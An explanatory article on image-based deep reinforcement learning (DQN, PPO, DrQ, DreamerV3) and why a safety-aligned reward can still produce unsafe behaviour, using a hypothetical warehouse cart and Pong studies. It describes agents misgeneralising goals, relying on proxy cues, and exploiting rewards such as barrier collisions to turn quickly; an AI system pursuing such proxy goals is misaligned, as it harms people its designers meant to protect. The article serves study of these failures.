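# Deep reinforcement learning from images, and why a safety-aligned reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in new scenes

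## What does it mean to learn control from images with a safety-aware reward?

Deep reinforcement learning from images trains machines to act on what a camera shows. A neural network receives camera frames and outputs commands, such as how far to turn a wheel. A computer scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. The network has to learn what a wall or a parcel looks like from the frames and the scores, without hand-written rules. Researchers have trained networks this way to play video games, pick up blocks with a robot arm and race simulated cars.

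Machines that move can do damage, so designers often build safety into the score by taking points off for collisions or keeping a separate count of dangerous events. Getting the score right is very important, but a network trained on a score that correctly marks every dangerous event can still act dangerously in a scene that differs from the training scenes.

### The basic vocabulary

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is its full condition at that moment, including where every object is and how fast it is moving. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. A run from start to finish is called an episode.

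The agent usually has no access to the state. Instead, it gets an observation, which here is one or more camera frames. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

In an early landmark, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used one network design for seven Atari games. The networks received only the video image, the change in game score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of legal moves. They had no access to the internal state of the emulator, the program that runs the games. They beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

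Rewards can arrive thousands of steps after the actions that earned them. Training therefore aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards have. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.9896 with ten decisions a second, so a reward loses half its weight for every 6.6 seconds of delay. Many training methods also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a given situation.

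A single frame rarely shows the whole state. In Pong, for example, it shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) notes that a network given only one frame cannot detect velocity of any type. Mnih and colleagues solved this by giving the network the last four frames together. The other common remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

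Hidden objects are harder to deal with, because four frames of a closed door contain no more information about the room behind it than one frame does. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a set of safety tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent gets a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. The agent cannot see what lies to its side or behind it, and at the higher difficulty levels obstacles also block part of the view ahead.

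Some camera tasks avoid this problem. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained robot arms using images from a camera placed outside the arm. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each of those images shows practically the entire workspace unobstructed, so it contains the same information as the state in a bulkier form. A camera carried by a vehicle shows only part of the scene, and objects can block its view.

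### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose a delivery cart with a camera on the front learns to drive in simulated warehouses. It earns a reward of 1 for every parcel it delivers. It also incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends in a hazard zone, such as a lane where forklifts run. A cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that counts unsafe events.

The arrangement follows a common research convention. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, hazards are circles on the ground that a simulated robot can roll straight through. By default, the cost is 1 on each step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

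Suppose γ = 0.99 and the cart has two parcels to deliver. If it goes round the forklift lane, it delivers them at steps 40 and 90, for a return of 0.67 + 0.40 = 1.07. If it cuts through the lane, it delivers them at steps 30 and 70, for a return of 1.23, but spends eight steps in the lane, for a cost of 8. The shortcut has the higher return, so only the cost marks it as bad. The designers then have to decide how much total cost they will accept.

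Nearly every hazard zone in the training warehouses has yellow paint on the floor. The simulator computes the cost by comparing the cart's coordinates with a map of the zones, so the paint has no effect on it.

### The score comes from the state, the actions come from pixels

As with the cart, a simulator or a set of instruments in a real building usually computes the training signal from the true state, while the policy works from pixels. HASARD formalises this by defining reward and cost as functions of the state and the action, with a separate function producing the image that the agent receives. Its costs depend on facts of the game, such as whether the agent is standing on lava, how far it fell or whether it hurt a bystander.

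*CRAX* (2026), a set of safety tasks, has five kinds of cost, all of which depend on physical quantities and not on how anything looks. They cover contact with obstacles or hazard regions, speed above a limit, height above a threshold, a forbidden limb touching the ground, and leaving the permitted area.

The racing agent shows the same split between the information used to calculate the reward and the information given to the policy. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms that the game calculates from the cars' actual positions and movements. The agent gains reward for progress along the centre line of the track. It loses reward for time with at least three tyres outside the track limits and for time in contact with a barrier, and both penalties increase with speed. It also gets a fixed penalty for any contact with an opponent, whether or not that opponent was in view. The policy receives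 a 64 by 64 pixel image, in which Lee and colleagues masked the rear-view mirror, and readings that a real car could take on board, such as its own speed and steering angle.

As in many methods, they trained the actor, the network that chooses actions, alongside a critic, a second network that estimates value and guides the actor's training. Here the critic received information the actor lacked: 177 points along the track edge, covering about six seconds of driving, and the movements of up to seven cars ahead and seven behind. Pinto and colleagues had introduced this asymmetric arrangement to camera-based robot learning because the full state is available in a simulator but seldom in the real world. Only the actor is used after training, so the critic's extra information is no longer needed.

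A policy trained this way can still perform well. The racing agent started last against the game's 19 built-in drivers, consistently finished first, and won by larger margins than a human champion. Pixels and a memory evidently gave it enough information to drive well on the tracks it had trained on. But the actor never receives the quantities used to calculate its reward. It can only respond to image features that correlated with those quantities during training, which for the warehouse cart include yellow paint.

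Engineers commonly fix the network's weights once training ends. From then on, the policy turns frames into actions without using the reward. If a cart running this policy rolls into a forklift lane in a new warehouse, the network does not change, even if someone is still recording safety penalties.

For the cart to keep learning from its reward in a new place, someone would have to map the new hazard zones and track the cart's position among them. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) explains that a detailed reward is relatively easy to write for training, but obtaining one in the place of use often takes substantial engineering. Their network instead keeps adjusting in use without any reward, through a side task such as working out which action came between two successive frames. This improved results in 31 of 36 test environments.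 The side task can help a network cope with unfamiliar images, but it carries no information about which places are hazardous.

Adding the score to the agent's observations does not guarantee safe behaviour either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that received its past reward as an input but kept following a misleading guide as that reward became increasingly negative.

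### Four ways to end up unsafe

Suppose the cart is in use and keeps driving through forklift lanes. There are four different explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The reward signal may have measured the wrong thing. If the map of the training warehouses left out the forklift lanes, the cart received no penalty for entering them, and training worked as designed but produced a bad result. A penalty of the wrong size has the same effect. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving. The racing reward also has a trace of this problem. It includes a barrier penalty because a car can use a collision with the barrier to change direction quickly, and a reward for progress alone doesn't discourage this.

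An agent can also be unsafe because training failed to optimise a correct signal. Ray and colleagues ran several algorithms in the same 18 environments with the same costs, though their robots used simulated range sensors rather than cameras. They measured how far each trained agent exceeded the permitted total cost, on a scale where an algorithm that ignored cost scored 1. Of two methods designed to respect the limit, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.026 and Constrained Policy Optimization scored 0.593. Both had the same signal, so the difference lies in the optimisation. This kind of failure at least shows up during training, if someone looks at the cost.

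The remaining two explanations involve a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently after the shift. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. The cart might fail similarly under dim night lighting, clipping shelves and drifting anywhere, including into a forklift lane.

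In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts competently after the shift but pursues something other than the rewarded goal. If the cart were moved to a warehouse with red forklift lanes and a yellow canteen floor, it might steer around the canteen and drive down the lanes, delivering parcels on time. "Avoid yellow" would be a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as "avoid hazard zones" in training but not elsewhere. The cart is hypothetical, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar error, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require a desire or an inner representation of a goal.

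The signal is at fault only in the first explanation, where it scores the wrong thing. The other three can occur even with a safety-aligned reward signal, which correctly scores unsafe behaviour as bad, using either a reward with penalties or a reward plus a cost. For example, correcting the map of hazard zones would not help a cart that learned to avoid yellow while training on a map that was already correct.

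The distinction between incompetence and goal misgeneralisation also matters for repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how its surroundings behave. Improving that model should reduce incompetence, but if the agent's learned estimate of reward is biased, it can make matters worse because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence only risks accidents. That seems right for very capable systems. The gap is smaller for a heavy cart among people, because the cost was meant to prevent accidents.

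Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation or a capability failure can depend on the definition used. Suppose the cart's network learned to distinguish a forklift lane from ordinary floor only by its yellow colour. Langosco and colleagues would count its smooth drive down a red lane as goal misgeneralisation, since their definition requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally test by asking whether a little extra tuning would bring out the intended behaviour. If the cart needed extensive retraining to recognise red lanes, it would fail that test, and they would count the same drive as a capability failure.

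## How does an agent learn actions from pixels and a score?

If the cart's network recognises forklift lanes only by their yellow paint, its training updates caused this. Each update is a small change to the network's weights that a learning algorithm calculates from the score. One such algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Another, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions more or less probable according to how well they turned out.

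DQN came first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a bridge between Q-learning, an older method for estimating the value of actions, and convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition.

### From a screen to a set of numbers

An Atari frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. They used a square only because their image-processing code required one. The input was the last four squares, 28,224 brightness values in all.

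Choices like these limit what an agent can learn. In a grey image, two colours of equal brightness look the same. The researchers also had the agent choose an action only every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so it could play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blink and the agent kept receiving the frames without them. The researchers used every third frame for that game.

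The input then goes through convolutional layers. The first layer has 16 filters, each a grid of weights covering a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames. The network multiplies each pixel by the weight over it, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The output is a coarse map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A second layer applies 32 filters to these maps, so it can respond to combinations of patterns. After that, 256 units combine information from the whole picture, and the last layer has one output for each legal action, of which the games had between 4 and 18.

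DQN's filters started from random weights, and nobody specified which patterns they should respond to, so the network had to learn to detect objects by playing. Some rival methods had much more help, because they subtracted the background and treated each of the 128 colours as a separate channel. Since many Atari games draw each kind of object in its own colour, this came close to giving the learner a map of the objects.

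### One update of a deep Q-network

Each output of the network is a Q-value. It estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(o, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(o′, a′) ]

Here o is the current stack of frames, a is the action, r is the reward that follows, o′ is the next stack, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available at that point. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action after it. (Strictly, the equation needs the whole history of frames and actions. Four frames are a practical substitute.)

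The algorithm uses the right-hand side as a target. Suppose the agent moves left in Breakout, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. Before the move, the network estimated the value of "left" at 5.5. For the new frames, its highest output is 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the error is 5.95 − 5.5 = 0.45. The algorithm changes every weight a little in the direction that raises the estimate for "left". Each change is proportional to the error and to how strongly that weight affects the estimate. If the episode had ended with that brick, there would be no next action to value, so the target would be 1, the error would be −4.5, and the update would lower the estimate.

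The 5 in this example is one of the network's own estimates and may be wrong. Only the reward of 1 comes from the game. Learning from estimates lets a reward influence the estimated values of earlier actions, but researchers already knew in 2013 that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with estimates that get worse instead of settling down.

A replay memory reduces this risk. Mnih and colleagues stored each experience as a record of the frames, the action, the reward and the next frames, and kept the most recent million. Each update used 32 records drawn at random. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would mean studying almost the same moment repeatedly. Learning in order also creates a feedback loop. If "left" becomes the preferred action, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen and soon has data about little else. *From Pixels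 to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), written by two members of the DeepMind team, reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

The 2015 version of DQN added a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the value of the next action and stays fixed for a while. Without it, the target can move with every update. Successive frames look alike, so raising the estimate for one frame toward its target usually raises the estimate for the next, which raises the target too. If the update in the Breakout example also lifted the next value from 5 to 5.3, the target would rise from 5.95 to 6.25.

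The agent starts by acting entirely at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions falls to 10%, where it stays for the rest of the ten million training frames. Without random actions, the agent might never try actions it currently underrates. Because scores differ so much between games, the researchers also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell a large reward from a small one. That would be a poor choice for the warehouse cart if its penalties were part of the reward, since bumping a shelf and hitting a person would count the same.

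### What the Atari scores measured

The 2013 tests compared DQN with random play and with an expert human, whose score was the median reached after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
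| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN did worst, relative to the human, in games that need long-term planning. During these tests it took 5% of its actions at random, which kept it from succeeding by repeating one memorised sequence of moves. A competing method, which evolved its networks, relied heavily on finding such sequences. The random moves tested whether DQN could recover from small disturbances, but the colours, the rules and the opponents' behaviour stayed the same as in training.

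The 2015 study used the same network design and training settings for all 49 games. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and on more than half it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional tester is 100%. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and broke them from there.

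Later agents did much better. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that agents succeeded across 57 games in 2020. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some agents average over 10,000% of the score of a human with two hours of practice, though a large gap to human world records remains. Such averages can mislead because a few easy games can dominate them. On the same scale, the 2013 agent averaged about 283% across two games, with about 560% in Breakout and under 6% in Seaquest.

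The basic method is still in use. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 26 Atari games with three convolutional layers, a replay memory of a million records and a target network that is refreshed every 10,000 decisions. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, which needs neither a target network nor a large replay memory. It runs many copies of a game in parallel and keeps the outputs of the network's layers within a steady range. PQN trained 50 times faster on Atari than the traditional DQN set-up, which runs only one game at a time. According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), PQN also replaces the one-step target with a blend of targets over longer spans.

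### Learning the actions directly with PPO

DQN needs a separate output for every action, which suits a joystick but not a steering wheel that can turn to any angle. PPO handles both. Its actor outputs a probability for each action or, for steering, the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws an angle. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm learns from data that the current policy has just collected, so it does not need a large store of old experience.

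PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which change the weights in this direction:

g = average of [ ∇ log π(a | o) × A ]

The term π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the change in the weights that would make that action more probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. A positive advantage makes the action more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less probable.

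Suppose the critic values the cart's position at a junction at 3.95. The cart turns right, earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and reaches a position that the critic values at 5. The turn was worth 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so its advantage is 5.95 − 3.95 = 2. This is the simplest estimate, and PPO usually adds the surprises from later steps, giving each successive one less weight. With the settings that Schulman and colleagues used, the weight falls by about 6% per step.

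Collecting experience is slow, so PPO goes over each batch several times. After the first change to the weights, however, the data comes from a policy that no longer quite exists. PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio ρ, the new probability of the action divided by the old one. It then maximises a clipped objective:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps the ratio within a range around 1. If the probability of the right turn has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. With an advantage of 2, the unclipped product is 3.0. With a clip range ε of 0.2, the ratio is clipped to 1.2, and the clipped product is 2.4. The objective takes the smaller number, min(3.0, 2.4) = 2.4. Raising the probability to 0.7 would still give 2.4, so the objective provides no incentive to raise it further using the same batch.

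Taking the minimum matters when the advantage is negative. With an advantage of −2 and the same ratio, the unclipped product is −3.0 and the clipped product is −2.4, so the objective takes −3.0. The action has become more probable although it was worse than expected, and the algorithm can still correct this in full because the unclipped product applies.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. A clip range of 0.2 scored 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the score was −0.39, worse than random, because training went very badly on one task. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, but it does not prevent unsafe behaviour in the warehouse, because a policy can still develop a dangerous habit in small steps.

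For the Atari tests, eight copies of a game ran side by side for 128 decisions each, and PPO trained on the resulting 1,024 decisions three times before collecting more. PPO learned quickly, with the best average score over the whole of training in 30 of 49 games, compared with 18 for the rival algorithm ACER and one for another, A2C. Over the last 100 episodes, however, PPO led in only 19 games and ACER in 28. On Venture, where rewards are rare, all three algorithms finished with a score of 0.

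### How the score reaches the filters

Both algorithms use backpropagation to change the convolutional filters as well as the last layer. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and calculates, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it.

In a much simplified example, a cart learns by Q-learning from a colour camera, because DQN's grey frames would lose the colour of the paint. Its designers subtract the cost from the reward. One filter happens to respond weakly to yellow. In the current frame its output is 0.8, and a single weight of −0.5 links it to the Q-value for "drive ahead". With the rest of the network included, the estimate of that Q-value is 2.0. The cart drives ahead into a forklift lane and gets a reward of −1. The highest Q-value in the next frame is 2.5, so the target is −1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 1.475 and the error is −0.525.

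The connecting weight changes in proportion to the error times the filter's output, −0.525 × 0.8 = −0.42. This makes it more negative, so yellow will count more heavily against driving ahead. Each weight inside the filter changes in proportion to the product of the error, the connecting weight and the value of the pixel beneath it. For a pixel with the value 0.9 in a colour channel where yellow paint is bright, the product is −0.525 × −0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24, so the filter will respond more strongly to yellow. A small learning rate scales down both changes, and thousands of such updates turn a filter that responds faintly to yellow into a yellow detector.

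The map of the hazard zones affected this calculation only through the −1. The calculation did not test whether yellow makes the lane dangerous. The update strengthened the filter because the filter was active when the estimate was too high and already counted against driving ahead. It would have strengthened a filter that responded to forklifts just as much if that filter had been equally active.

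Each of these products also contains the error. Once the yellow-detector predicts the penalty well, the errors in front of painted lanes shrink towards zero, and so do the updates to all the other filters. A filter that could pick out lanes by their tyre marks would describe the hazard better, but training strengthens it little further if the yellow-detector already predicts the penalty.

In PPO, the critic's error favours features that help predict return, and the advantage favours features that help the actor increase it. When the actor and critic share convolutional layers, both signals shape the same filters. Garcin and McInroe (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that when the networks are separate, their features hold different kinds of information.

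Experiments on a toy game give some direct support for this account. In Catch, a paddle has to be under a falling ball, and the only reward is 1 for a successful catch. *An initial attempt of combining visual selective attention with deep reinforcement learning* (2018) examined the last convolutional layer of a DQN on this game under different rewards and discount factors, including a condition with zero reward. The layer's maps preserved the layout of the image, but the strength of their activations depended on the reward, so the filters had learned a mixture of visual content and its value.

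### Good scores from the wrong part of the picture

Pong has the same structure as the painted warehouse. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height almost always matches the ball's. A network can use either height to position its own paddle.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Pong with PPO, using DQN's convolutional design and stacks of four frames. The agents scored well until the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it active in the game. The agents then failed even to catch the ball, which was still visible, because they had learned to move according to the opponent's paddle. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that performance also drops if the opponent stays visible but stops moving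 while the ball travels towards the agent.

The reward in Pong is hard to fault, since it counts points won and lost. But in the training games, the agents never lost points for watching the wrong object. Importance maps, the usual inspection tool, did not reveal the problem. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and on these maps the agents had seemed to move for sensible reasons.

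Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault with a different kind of agent, which works from a list of named objects and the relations between them. They removed the opponent's position from the distances the agent could use, so it had to rely on the ball. This shows that the shortcut was avoidable, but the remedy is demanding because someone must first suspect the right feature. The researchers also assumed that a separate program had already found the objects in each image.

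An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), mapped which pixels influenced a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's output depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The paper's explanation is that the game is fully deterministic, so the agent can exploit a predictable course of play without checking the ball in every frame. This interpretation deserves some caution, because similar maps were misleading for the agents of Delfosse and colleagues.

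*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this more cleanly by controlling what each agent received. The experiment used a deterministic version of Pong that restarted after the first point, with a progress bar at the top of the screen that counted frames. One agent received only the game field, and another received only the progress bar. Both reached almost zero regret in training, meaning they did about as well as possible. Every game ran the same way, so an agent could learn where to move from the time alone, and the training score could not show whether it was following the ball.

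In *GaussFly* (2026), a study of camera-guided drones, the PPO baseline often responded to background textures instead of obstacles. The study was promoting an alternative to PPO, so the baseline may not have performed as well as it could have, but the finding matches the Pong results.

### When the vision comes ready-made

Learning to see from the score alone is slow, so many designers now add other signals, such as altered copies of the training images or a world model's predictions. Others start with a vision network already trained on a large collection of pictures. *WireCraft* (2026), a set of simulated tasks in which robots handle cables, does this. Its camera policy first learns to imitate a policy that has access to the state. PPO then refines the camera policy while the main vision network stays frozen. In the actor, PPO can change only a final layer and the amount of random variation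 in the actions.

Reward has less influence over the filters in such a system, and it may have little even when nothing is frozen. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that combine a vision network with a language model. At 11 points in training, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier, to see how much of the game's state they could recover from the vision network. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the probe's accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%, with no upward trend. Accuracy improved in the language model's layers, and the model shifted its attention from the text towards the image. The researchers note that steady accuracy does not prove that the vision network stayed the same, but most of the useful change apparently lay in how the model used the visual information.

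A ready-made vision network would probably give the cart good features for forklifts, racks and painted lines from the start, so it would not have to learn what a forklift looks like through penalties. The score would still determine which features the policy relies on. The colour yellow is easy to use and predicts the penalty almost perfectly in the training warehouses.

The exceptions are the few hazard lanes without paint. When the simplified cart drives into one, its yellow filter outputs zero and the estimate is too high. The whole correction is then applied to the other active features, such as those for tyre marks or a parked forklift. These are the updates that could train the cart to recognise a lane by something other than its colour, but they are rare. If 5% of lanes have no paint and one stored experience in 50 is an entry into a lane, then one experience in 1,000 is an entry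 into an unpainted lane, or about one in every 31 batches of 32. Errors at painted lanes shrink during training, so errors at unpainted lanes make up a growing share of the remaining error, and a long run may eventually produce a second detector. If every lane had paint, these updates would never occur, however long training lasted.

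## Why are images harder to learn from than measurements, and what has helped?

A cart that received its own coordinates and a map of the hazard zones could work out its distance to the nearest forklift lane from a few numbers, without having to detect yellow paint. A cart with a camera has to work out that distance from thousands of pixel values, and it can learn which pixels matter only from the score.

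The reward gives an agent little guidance on how to interpret an image, because it is often zero and may depend on something the agent did much earlier. In ordinary image recognition, by contrast, every training picture has a correct label. The data are also scarce. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) say that agents that have to learn quickly usually have 10,000 to 100,000 steps from a few hundred episodes, with many frames nearly alike.

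They showed the effect by training soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from stored experience, on three simulated robot tasks with five image networks of 220,000 to 2.4 million weights. Agents with larger networks performed worse. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its stored frames and makes poor estimates on new ones. All five networks did poorly on walking, the hardest task.

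Frames also leave out part of the state, and stacking more of them doesn't always help. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes drone race tracks where the camera view is identical at two points but the drone has to fly a different way at each. The drone can only choose correctly if it keeps track of how far round the course it is.

Practice on real machines is slow, and a half-trained policy can break things. Simulation avoids the damage, but rendering an image takes much more computing than reading a position. Researchers have therefore tried to help policies learn more from each frame, to replace some practice with predictions, and to let a policy with access to the state do the early learning.

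### Shifting each frame by a few pixels

Kostrikov and colleagues called their method DrQ, for data-regularised Q. Each time the algorithm draws a frame from the replay memory, it adds a four-pixel border by repeating the edge pixels, then crops the frame back to its original 84 by 84 pixels at a random position. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 81 possible positions, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice and has less chance to memorise it.

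The alteration must leave the value of every action unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring the cart's view of a junction would swap left and right while the stored action remained "turn left". A shift of a few pixels is usually harmless. DrQ also uses this requirement directly. If two shifted copies of a frame should have the same value, the algorithm can average the network's estimates for them. With two copies of the next frame, the target becomes:

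y = r + γ × ½ [ Q(f₁(o′), a₁′) + Q(f₂(o′), a₂′) ]

Here f₁ and f₂ are two random shifts, and a₁′ and a₂′ are the actions the actor picks for the two shifted copies. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the estimates for the two copies are 4.6 and 5.4, the first copy alone would give a target of 5.55 and the second 6.35. The algorithm uses their average, 5.95. It also makes two shifted copies of the current frame and trains the network towards this target on both.

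Kostrikov and colleagues compared DrQ with a SAC agent that received the simulator's internal state instead of images. The table gives scores out of 1,000, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | DrQ from images, 100,000 steps | SAC from state, 100,000 steps | DrQ from images, 500,000 steps | SAC from state, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 901 | 672 | 938 | 927 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 759 | 812 | 868 | 870 |
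| Reacher Easy | 601 | 919 | 942 | 975 |
| Cheetah Run | 344 | 228 | 660 | 772 |
| Walker Walk | 612 | 604 | 921 | 964 |
| Ball In Cup Catch | 913 | 957 | 963 | 979 |

After 500,000 steps, the averages across the six tasks are 882 from images and 915 from the state. SAC-AE, an earlier method that learned from images and also trained its network to reconstruct them, averaged 743. Some of the 100,000-step scores varied widely between runs, so small differences there mean little. Still, the images evidently contained nearly all the information these tasks required, and overfitting had caused much of the earlier gap. The tasks are visually fairly simple, with one simulated robot in view and no clutter, so a warehouse would be a harder test.

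*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) introduced a successor, DrQ-v2, which kept the random shifts. According to *V-Simba* (2026), DrQ-v2's design has become the default for many newer methods, although its small image network leaves room for improvement.

Random shifts don't stop the cart from relying on the lane's yellow colour, because moving an image by four pixels doesn't change its colours. Changing the colours or backgrounds is a separate remedy, meant for scenes that look different from those in training.

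### Practising inside a learned model

A world model lets an agent practise without a real or simulated environment. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

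DreamerV3 first uses an encoder to turn each frame and a running memory into a compact code. The memory and the code together form the latent state. At each step, the model updates the memory using the previous code and action. Another part of the model predicts the next code from the memory alone, before the next frame arrives. Other parts use the latent state to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to redraw the frame.

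Training compares all these predictions with recorded experience. If the redrawn frame is wrong, the encoder has left out information required to redraw it. If the predicted code differs from the one the encoder produces from the real frame, the model has wrongly predicted how the scene changes. These comparisons give a detailed training signal for every frame, even when the reward is zero.

The actor and critic then learn from invented sequences. The algorithm starts from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action, and the model predicts the next code and the reward. This repeats for 16 steps without any frames. Researchers call it imagination. The algorithm works backwards through each sequence to estimate the return:

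R = r + γ × c × [ (1 − λ) × v′ + λ × R′ ]

The world model predicts the reward r and the chance c that the episode continues. The critic estimates the value v′ of the next latent state, and R′ is the return already calculated for that state. λ sets the balance between v′ and R′. Suppose the world model simulates the cart entering a forklift lane, with r = −1, c = 1, v′ = 2.5 and R′ = 2.1. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997, R is −1 + 0.997 × (0.125 + 1.995) ≈ 1.11. If the critic had valued the starting point at 2, the actor would become less likely to drive ahead there, because the return is below that estimate.

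Sixteen steps cover only 0.18 seconds in Verraest and colleagues' racing drone, which uses the same method. The actor learns about anything that happens later through the critic's estimates.

DreamerV3 outperformed DrQ-v2 on a set of 20 control tasks with only images as input and a limit of a million steps. In DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms, it used 100 million frames to pass the scores that two earlier agents had reached after a billion steps. Those agents weren't designed to save data, so the comparison somewhat overstates DreamerV3's advantage in data efficiency.

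DreamerV3's most famous result came from the video game Minecraft, where a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items to reach a diamond. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained there found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. At the game's normal speed of 20 steps a second, the same number of steps would take about 58 days of continuous play, far too long for most robots. Simpler skills need less practice. Verraest and colleagues cite an earlier Dreamer robot that learned to walk from one hour of real practice, though it used joint and body sensors rather than a camera.

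World models such as DreamerV3 also learn visual features by reconstructing images, as well as by predicting reward. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state, DreamerV3 lost much less performance than when they removed the influence of image reconstruction. For the warehouse cart, reconstruction could preserve information about tyre marks even after yellow paint had become a reliable predictor of penalties. But it can neglect small details, which cover few pixels and so add little to the error. In *Dream to Fly*, a drone study by Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), yellow lines on the floor became recognisable in the reconstructed frames only late in training.

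The reward predictor can still learn the wrong cue. If it predicts a penalty wherever there is yellow paint, the policy trains in imagined warehouses where yellow paint incurs the penalty. SafeDreamer, a variant, also predicts cost, and its cost predictions could have the same weakness.

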